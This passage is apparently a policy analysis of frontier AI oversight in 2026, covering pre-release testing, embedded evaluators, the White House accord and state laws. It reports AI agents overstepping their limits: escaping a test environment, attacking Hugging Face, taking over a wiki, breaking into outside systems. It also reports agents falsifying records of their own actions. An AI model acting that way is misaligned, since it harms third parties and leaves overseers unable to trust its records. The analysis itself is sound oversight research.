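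OpenAI published its own blueprint in June 2026, about a week before Amodei's essay. It would require companies to have the American centre evaluate their most capable models before public release, once the centre had enough staff and expertise. The centre could recommend changes but not block a release. The company would have to publish the findings and its response, and if the centre missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

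The nearest thing to the American standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed is the three companies' planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

| | Amodei's agency | OpenAI's blueprint | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A government agency or authorised private testers | The US centre | SAFA or the US centre (undecided) |
| Legal duty to take part | Yes | Yes, once the centre is ready | No |
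| Power to block a release | Yes | No | None reported |
| Main sanction | No release | Bad publicity, with liability if harm follows | None reported |

In a line-by-line review of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that an evaluator must be able to withhold permission to act as a gate on release. Publicity and lawsuits might be enough for most risks, but neither can undo a catastrophe. Khan also objects to the deadline rule because it removes the safeguard when the centre is overloaded. A late test could instead trigger a short extension.

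OpenAI's reason for the deadline is still fair. Without it, an understaffed office could hold up a harmless model indefinitely, and officials who are blamed for accidents but not for delays would have little reason to hurry. A bill under discussion in the House implies a budget of about $100 million a year for the centre, ten times its current budget. Khan expects the main difficulty to be hiring experts, because AI companies pay them far more. Khan adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could test the models itself instead of waiting for a private testing industry to grow.

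Amodei's plan depends even more on good tests, because its agency could stop a sale. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how much AI is improving itself, two of the dangers the agency would have to judge. Aviation inspectors know much more about what makes an aircraft fail. Amodei admits that regulators often lack the information they need and says this was a good reason to ask only for transparency in 2023 and 2024. Evidence such as the hacking ability of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview changed Amodei's mind. That evidence strongly supports compulsory hacking tests, where testers can check whether an attack works, but gives less support to letting officials block models over dangers they cannot yet measure.

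Some members of Congress are also interested in binding rules. In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). They also wanted agencies to test whether models can escape the closed environments where companies try them out.

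### How a common test changes the race

If a law makes every company wait equally long before releasing a model, careful companies keep most of the sales they would otherwise lose by delaying. But the wait alone may not be enough, because a company can still gain by cutting corners elsewhere.

Take the payoffs from the original two-company example, which fill the first row below, and suppose that a compulsory wait moves one point from the lone racer back to its careful rival. Suppose also that a racing company fails the test half the time and a careful one fails a tenth of the time. If a failure costs three points, because the company must fix its model before selling it, Company A can expect these payoffs:

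| | Both careful | Only A races | Only A is careful | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No common test | 6 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Same wait for both | 6 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Same wait, and failure costs 3 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

If the wait is the only deterrent, A still prefers to race when B is careful, because racing gives A a payoff of 7 and being careful gives it 6. If failure carries a heavy penalty, A does better by being careful whatever B does.

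Let q be a racing company's chance of failing, c a careful company's chance, and L the cost of failure. If B is careful, A prefers to be careful too when

6 − cL > 7 − qL, or (q − c)L > 1

The test therefore has to distinguish careful companies from careless ones, and the penalty for failing has to be large enough. With a three-point penalty, a racing company must be at least 34 percentage points more likely to fail than a careful one. If the penalty is one point or less, even a perfect test cannot make care the better choice against a careful rival. The penalty under OpenAI's blueprint might be that small if bad publicity does a company little harm. Amodei's agency could impose a much larger penalty, but it would fall mainly on careless companies only if the test were accurate.

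Voluntary testing can leave the pressure to race unchanged or make it slightly worse. Under the June order, a company that gives the government 30 days delays its own launch, while a rival that declines can launch immediately. Companies might still volunteer to please the government or avoid a stricter law, but the least careful company has the most to gain by declining.

Confidential results weaken the incentive further, because customers cannot reward a company for passing. Companies also cannot see whether their rivals took the test, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model firms hold back only if they can see each other doing so. Confidential results can still give companies a reason to pass, though. Nuclear inspectors also keep their ratings secret, but the plants' insurer can act on their reports. The government could create a similar incentive by refusing to buy models that fail.

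Even a strict test before release would leave much of the race unaffected. A company can train its next model while the government examines the current one, and it can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's closed test environment in July 2026 did so during internal testing, when a rule about releases would not have applied. OpenAI's blueprint includes regular outside assessments of models that companies use internally, which are meant to cover this gap. Embedded evaluators could also do these assessments.

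### What testing costs

How much a delay matters depends on how far behind competitors are. The UK's AISI found that the leading open-weight models, including China's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. That lead is shrinking, since AISI measured it at six to ten months through most of 2025. A 30-day wait would use up between a seventh and a quarter of the current lead, while the 90 days in the rejected draft would have used up two fifths to three quarters. A month's delay therefore looks tolerable, at least for hacking, but a three-month review of every model would give American companies a serious reason to resist.

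An American rule would not delay Chinese developers that release models for anyone to download. The American centre assessed GLM-5.2 only after its release, when it could warn people about the model but not stop its spread.

Waiting also keeps useful models from people who need them. Under the June order, even hospitals and banks that could use a new model to find security flaws in their own software may have to wait until the government finishes testing it. Testing can also become much slower than anyone intended. In the same essay where he asks for an aviation-style agency, Amodei criticises drug regulators, which typically take seven to eight years to process a new medicine, partly because they assume that most drugs will fail. An AI agency could develop the same habit after its first embarrassing mistake. A fixed time limit would guard against that, as would exempting minor updates from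 full tests.

Some secrecy is necessary, because a company that knows the test questions can train its model to pass, and a detailed report on a weakness can help attackers. But the government can publish the threshold, the time limit and the way to appeal without revealing the questions. Keeping these secret adds little security and makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether officials treat every company alike. This is a practical concern because the White House has tightened its control of the American centre. Amodei calls for safeguards against political favouritism in his proposal, but any administration that wanted to punish one company or help another would be tempted to use an agency that can block a product.

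Compulsory tests help incumbents partly because the cost is hardest on newcomers. Khan compares that cost to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier. A high threshold exempts small developers until they reach the frontier, but they then have to pay just as they start to compete with the leaders.

The leading companies may also help to write the tests. OpenAI wants the centre to develop its methods with frontier developers, and Khan warns that a neutral law based on the industry's own measurements would in effect be the industry's law. The expertise can come from outside the companies being tested. In October 2026 the centre's partnership with the data company Scale produced its first benchmark, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes as a way for agencies to judge the risks of AI in chemistry. Such help is useful, but a contractor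 that also does business with AI developers has its own interests, so the government needs enough expert staff to check the work.

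## Outside evaluators placed inside AI companies

A test before release reveals little about how a company trained the model or what it is doing with models it has not released. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outsiders see both, by giving a team of independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access. He also asked governments to require the same of other frontier developers. ABC News reported that the embedded evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its promises, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models and how the finished models behave.

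### What access inside a company adds

Anyone with an account can test a public model by asking it questions, which is roughly how OpenAI tested Claude in 2025. Such a test shows how the finished model responds to whatever the tester thought of asking. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell from published scores whether training has made a model safer or merely taught it to do well on the tests. An evaluator who can see which behaviour the training rewarded has a better chance of telling which happened. Only someone inside the company can see whether managers ignored a warning, or how much of its research an unreleased model is already doing.

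Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes station in banks. The access is similar, but the authority is very different.

| | Tester using a public interface | Embedded evaluator | Bank supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can examine | A finished model's answers | Internal tools, data and staff | Internal records and staff |
| Gets access from | An ordinary account | The company's permission | The law |
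| Can publish findings | Yes | Yes, after the company removes secrets | Usually not |
| Can order changes | No | No | Yes |

Rules on publication matter much more for embedded evaluators than for bank supervisors. A bank supervisor can work in secret because the regulator can force a bank to act, while an embedded evaluator can only persuade the company or inform the public.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

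When Anthropic made its promise, Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) that evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR had begun to receive this access by 15 October. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July.

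Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the METR team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still make them remove some sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR takes no payment from the companies for these assessments and raises money from donors. METR (2025) said in November that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in the following year. It accepts free use of the companies' models, which it needs to analyse large amounts of data. Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Free model use does not fully meet that standard, because a company that ended METR's access could also take away one of its main research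 tools.

No law requires Anthropic to keep the evaluators. SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke at will. That seems correct, although ending the arrangement after such a public promise would be embarrassing. In November, Amodei proposed that federal law require embedded evaluators, which would take the decision away from the companies.

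OpenAI's promise is much vaguer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" in September and said that OpenAI would do the same, but the company does not appear to have announced a permanent team or the terms it would work under. METR had already worked at OpenAI that summer, on a single investigation with a fixed list of questions.

### What METR found at Anthropic

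On 5 November, METR published its first assessment based on this deeper access. The work ran from 12 August, a month before Amodei's announcement, to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held around fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

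METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

The access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private assessments of how much AI was speeding up its research. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in private. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

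In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version would have found it much harder to reach that judgement.

The public still has to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers." METR could share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and tell readers whether its findings depended on that material.

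Anthropic's reason is fair, because publishing a research method that speeds up AI development would help every rival go faster. But Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgements whose evidence is hidden, and METR's assessment shows how hard that problem is to avoid. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under stricter terms that let Anthropic veto all of it. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had read only its internal risk report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal. Evaluators with deeper access get better evidence, though the public may see a smaller share of it.

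### The investigation at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face in July gave outsiders a chance to study a serious failure soon after it happened. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another during the test, but they found a way to communicate.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Agents also looked for ways to tamper with the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the records the investigators checked contained false entries, although all the false entries they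 found were small experiments.

That last finding affects every kind of outside oversight. An evaluator inside a company relies heavily on records of what its models did. If models learn to falsify those records, even an honest company may hand over misleading evidence.

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They initially worked with about 285 records, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied a broader set of 1,196 records, including some they already had. They substantially revised their report as a result. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits, but the account could have been much less complete if the company had stopped at the original two days.

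Six days was still a short time, since three people can put in at most 18 working days in that period, while METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of about 140. The investigators spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but could not run the main model involved or search the company's systems themselves. There was far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which had worse judgement than human researchers. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. The investigators spot-checked the agents' work where they could.

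OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier called for investigations that trace such behaviour to its root causes, and acknowledged that these might take weeks or months.

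Leaving out the wider pattern mattered. Nolan reported in September that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier, separate episode in which its agents took over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits. An evaluator with continuing access might have learned of it at the time. Investigators who arrive after a disclosed accident, with a list of agreed questions, can easily miss an accident the company has not disclosed.

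OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The investigators said that, apart from the cases they noted, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

METR needs good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues admit they were aware that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. This affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

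### The three dismissals

About a month after METR published its findings, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own inquiry into the incident, and Wang was a programme manager.

OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but has not publicly specified what the three researchers did. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

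The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. He replied, "Talking to METR was my job" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

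In a joint letter on 8 October, they denied leaking to the press concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its newest model, and any wrongdoing in their communications with METR. They said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access, and urged it to keep its promise to embed evaluators.

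Without the details, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since companies have to protect secrets even from people with good intentions. Either way, the dispute could weaken outside evaluation. The investigators at OpenAI and the evaluators at Anthropic both learned a lot from talking to staff. Employees who think they could lose their jobs over such a conversation will say less, and an evaluator may never know what they held back.

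Companies could reduce this problem by writing down, before an evaluator arrives, what staff may share and who decides unclear cases. A rule against punishing staff for answering an evaluator's questions honestly would also help. The company could still dismiss someone who sold secrets or passed them to a rival.

### Capture, secrets and a shortage of people

SE Gyges considers METR too close to the industry to be independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

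METR's record gives some reassurance that it does not simply approve what it sees. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. The November finding about the early-warning threshold was also unwelcome. But METR has so far agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, and disagreement will be harder when it could cost a company billions of dollars. It would help to use several evaluators and to have someone other than the company choose them.

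Evaluators who work with several rival companies also learn each company's secrets. METR has carried out trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its rules set six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026).

These precautions are necessary. METR (2026) disclosed in August that in March attackers stole a key for using public models, and that in May attackers tried to reach its internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near-misses. Having evaluators work on a company's own laptops and premises should reduce this danger, because fewer secrets have to leave the company.

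Finding enough evaluators may be harder than protecting the secrets. Placing six evaluators at each of five frontier developers would take only 30 people, but they would need to understand the newest models and have no financial stake in the companies they assess. Many of the people who know these systems best have worked for the companies and may own shares in them. Pay is also a problem, both for a non-profit and for the government's testing centre. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would let less experienced staff do more of the work and make it easier for a second team to check the results.

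### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

Embedded evaluators could weaken the incentive to race by telling each company what its rivals are doing before those rivals release anything. This would shorten the lags in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The benefit depends on how often an evaluator would approve a company that is racing. In the earlier example of a customers' boycott, Company A slows down only if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to be careful. Suppose A starts at 40 percent, and evaluators placed inside companies would give a good report to 90 percent of careful companies and 30 percent of racing ones. Out of 100 companies like B, 36 would be careful and get a good report, and 18 would be racing and get one. A good report on B therefore raises A's confidence that B is careful to 36 out of 54, or 67 percent, and A slows down.

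If the evaluator is too friendly and approves 70 percent of racing companies, 42 of them get a good report. A's confidence then rises only to 46 percent (36 out of 78), and A keeps racing. A captured evaluator would therefore be useless for this purpose, even if every company had one.

Honest evaluators also need something they can measure. Suppose the companies agreed to improve their models no more than 1.5 times as fast as they did before October 2025. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models 2 times as fast, which would break the limit, but METR would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3, which would be within it. Even after eleven weeks with unusually deep access, METR could not have said confidently whether Anthropic was complying. Cotra warns that companies do not yet make safety claims precise enough for outsiders to verify. Evaluators could more easily check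 narrower promises, such as a promise to complete a particular safety test before starting the next training run.

Publishing evaluators' findings could also make the race worse. A rival that reads Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before may decide to speed up, much as in Ding's model of safety warnings. The news would be less alarming if the rival could also see that Anthropic had started to slow down. METR's estimate provides little evidence of whether it has, because the estimate mostly covers the year before Amodei called for slower progress.

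To solve the problem, each of the leading companies would need evaluators with similar access who report on the same things. Evaluators inside Anthropic alone may show OpenAI and Google DeepMind whether it is holding back, but Anthropic learns nothing about those companies. It would be taking a risk if it slowed down relying on Altman's promise.

Embedded evaluators hinder innovation fairly little compared with a compulsory wait before release. They can work while a company trains and sells its models, so they need not delay anything unless they find a problem. The company mainly gives up some staff time and accepts a greater risk of leaks.

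## The White House accord of September 2026 and earlier promises

On 29 September 2026, less than three weeks after Amodei promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to bring in an outside auditor, so a looser version of Anthropic's promise now covers its main American rivals. The accord is a voluntary public promise, with no legal penalty of its own for breaking it. AI companies made two large sets of such promises in 2023 and 2024, and how those fared is the best available guide to how well this one will last.

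### What the six companies signed

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The text fits on one page. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of it, including its four "layers of controls and audits":

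1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models do not break into computer systems.
2. **An internal team.** This team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls work.
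4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law. The passage about computer systems came after Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI reported incidents of their own.

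The first layer applies during training, so it covers models that a test before release would miss. The fourth, a board committee, could be the most useful because it could hear a safety team's warnings when executives dismiss them. On the day of the signing, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. How much a committee helps depends on the board. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he might replace directors who block a product over his objections.

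Zuckerberg also drafted the accord. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces the idea to a state dinner for China's president the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Zuckerberg talked there with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and that Huang then helped to win over the other guests. Zuckerberg and Huang had both publicly opposed new AI rules. This may explain why none of the four layers would make a company delay a launch, though it doesn't make them a bad idea.

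The heads of Microsoft and Amazon's founder attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed on the accord, but neither company signed.

### The deadlines of December and January

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the White House published dates that it had agreed with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

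| Deadline | What each company has to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to have a committee of independent directors meet to check compliance |

The dates are an improvement because they make it possible to see whether a company has done anything. But each company sets the standards for its own audit, so one with low standards could pass easily. Each company also has to hire its auditor a month before it has to settle those standards. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline in the table before anyone had tested any of its controls.

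The accord also lets each company choose its auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors and calls the problem a giant loophole. The objection is sound, because a company that picks and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter rules on who may audit. The Standards Authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would set qualifications for auditors, but it won't exist until after the companies have hired their auditors.

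### What the accord leaves out

None of the four layers limits the pace of development. A company could keep every promise in the accord and still train its next model as fast as its chip supply allows.

The accord also gives no one outside the company the power to stop a release. An auditor who finds that the controls don't work reports this to the board committee, which must make sure the company fixes the problem. A cautious committee might hold the model back in the meantime, but it doesn't have to. The accord would not have required OpenAI to halt the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, as the company did the day before the signing, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

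The reports go to the company's own directors, and the four layers do not require the company to share the reports with rivals, customers or the government. This limits the accord's effect on racing, because OpenAI's board does not see the results of an audit of Google.

The administration has filled one of the gaps, at least formally. In October its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their models. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, attributes the demand to an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, one of the task force's leaders, will build an early-warning system for hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The task force gave itself 120 days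 from 15 October, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The Biden White House announced the first large set of promises in July 2023. Seven companies signed (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and nine more joined over the following year. Their eight commitments included testing models before release with some help from independent experts, protecting unreleased models from theft, labelling AI-generated images and sound, and publishing what their models can and cannot do. An executive order that October required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results, until Trump revoked it in January 2025.

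In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set out thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

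| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| Chinese companies | None | Yes, including Zhipu | None |
| Outside check | Some testing by independent experts | Outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Auditor for every company |
| Danger thresholds | No | Yes, which each company sets for itself | No |
| Promise to stop | No | Yes | No |
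| Legal penalty | None | None | None |

The 2026 accord calls for a firmer outside check than either earlier set of promises and gives directors a clear job. But it is weaker than the Seoul commitments on the question that matters most for racing, which is whether companies will stop in an extreme case. Five of its six signatories promised in 2024 that they would, and Nvidia joined them later. The accord neither cancels nor repeats that promise.

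### How well companies kept them

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed checklist and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, but the average was a little above half. Scores were lowest for protecting models from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

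A company may have scored low because it disclosed little, rather than because it was careless. This is especially likely for security, since companies have good reason to keep the details of their defenses secret. But a promise that nobody can check does little to reassure rivals, even if the company is keeping it. All 16 companies had made the same promises, yet the best scored far above the average.

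The Seoul commitments were easier to check because signatories promised to publish a safety framework by a deadline. In 2025, METR found that 12 of the 20 signatories had published one. The 12 included all the leading American developers, so the promise had some effect where it mattered most. Several of these companies had no framework before the summit.

Companies found it easier to publish a framework than to follow it at every launch. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the first safety document on it some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. The commitments were worded loosely enough that both positions were arguable, a common problem when companies and governments negotiate promises in a hurry before a summit.

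### The promise to pause

The promises to stop at a danger threshold have been the least durable. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened theirs during 2025 and 2026.

Anthropic's reversal was the most striking because the company had invented this kind of promise. In 2023 it said it would pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it replaced that rule with a plan to publish regular risk reports and safety goals, and to consider a delay in narrower circumstances. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research on the newest models. It also said that testing had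 proved less conclusive than it had hoped, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

OpenAI had made its own promise conditional in April 2025, saying it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote that how far it follows its framework may depend on whether other companies adopt similar measures, because one company's precautions do much less good if the others take none. Meta promised in 2025 to stop work on a model that reached its highest level of risk, but it has since softened that promise too.

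These reasons have some merit. They describe the payoff of 2 that a careful company gets when its rival races, and Kaplan's argument is close to what the theory in the earlier sections predicts. If a pause by one company would let a less careful one take the lead, keeping the promise might make the world less safe. But each company made its promise knowing that it had rivals. A promise to stop that lapses when a competitor speeds up would not protect the public in the one situation where it would need protection.

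The argument is also hard for outsiders to test, because the company judging how dangerous its rivals are also benefits from dropping the promise. Anthropic was more honest about this in June 2026, when it offered to slow down if others verifiably did so, than in its old pledge, because it stated the condition under which a pause would be in its interest.

### When a promise can hold

Reputation can sometimes do the work of a fine. In the two-company example, a racing company gets 8 if its rival is careful, while a careful one gets 6. Suppose that both have promised to be careful and that a company loses R points if outsiders catch it breaking its word, which happens with probability d. Racing against a careful rival is now worth 8 − dR, so the promise holds if

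8 − dR < 6, or dR > 2

If outsiders catch one breach in four, R has to be above 8, the racer's total potential gain. If auditors catch three in four, an R of 2.7 is enough. This is the best argument for the accord's third layer. That layer would work much better if the auditors' findings became public, because a breach that only the directors hear about doesn't damage the racer's reputation.

But the companies that weakened their promises to pause did so openly, by rewriting the promise and announcing the change. An auditor can't catch that because nothing is hidden, and it embarrasses a company much less than breaking the promise would. The embarrassment is even milder when several companies do it within a year or so, since none looks worse than the rest. The accord is easy to revise in the same way, because each company writes its own minimum standards and can lower them later.

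### Three states turn promises into duties

California was the first state to legally require AI companies to follow their own safety frameworks. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came into force in January 2026. Large developers still decide what to promise, but they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and can be fined for not following it. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

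New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration for the companies the act covers.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Safety framework | Public | Public |
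| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California counts a company as a frontier developer if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a level that only the largest training runs reach.

Illinois goes further on audits. Its law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to do so. Illinois passed it two months before the accord was signed, while the accord's signatories accepted that a law might one day make sense. The law's yearly cycle also sets a deadline for finishing an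 audit, which the White House left out.

The fines are small for these companies, since $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company above the threshold. In the earlier invented example, where each week of delay cost a company $30 million in lost business, a $1 million fine would cost it less than a six-hour delay. The laws probably work more through publicity, lawsuits and the risk of repeated violations than through the fines.

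The California and New York laws also do little to stop companies from rewriting their frameworks. A company in California can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because the state can punish a company for breaking a specific promise but not for making a vague one, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise less. The laws require companies to have a framework, but they do not restore the promise to pause, and neither state lets officials block a release.

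The reporting duties are harder to escape because a company cannot revise the 72-hour deadline. Every large developer faces the same deadline, so none falls behind a rival by reporting honestly. The revenue threshold exempts start-ups, but it also exempts a rich laboratory that trains powerful models and has nothing to sell yet.

How much the laws achieve will depend on the officials who apply them. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will have consequences in the rest of the country and abroad. Congress could also pre-empt the states' AI laws, as it has tried to do before (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

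### The argument over self-policing

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". He based his case partly on expertise, telling reporters that the models are very complex and hard for an outsider to get into. He also said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse AI, and that the United States must not stifle a technology in which it leads China. Johnson added that technical progress had made an earlier House report on AI legislation obsolete.

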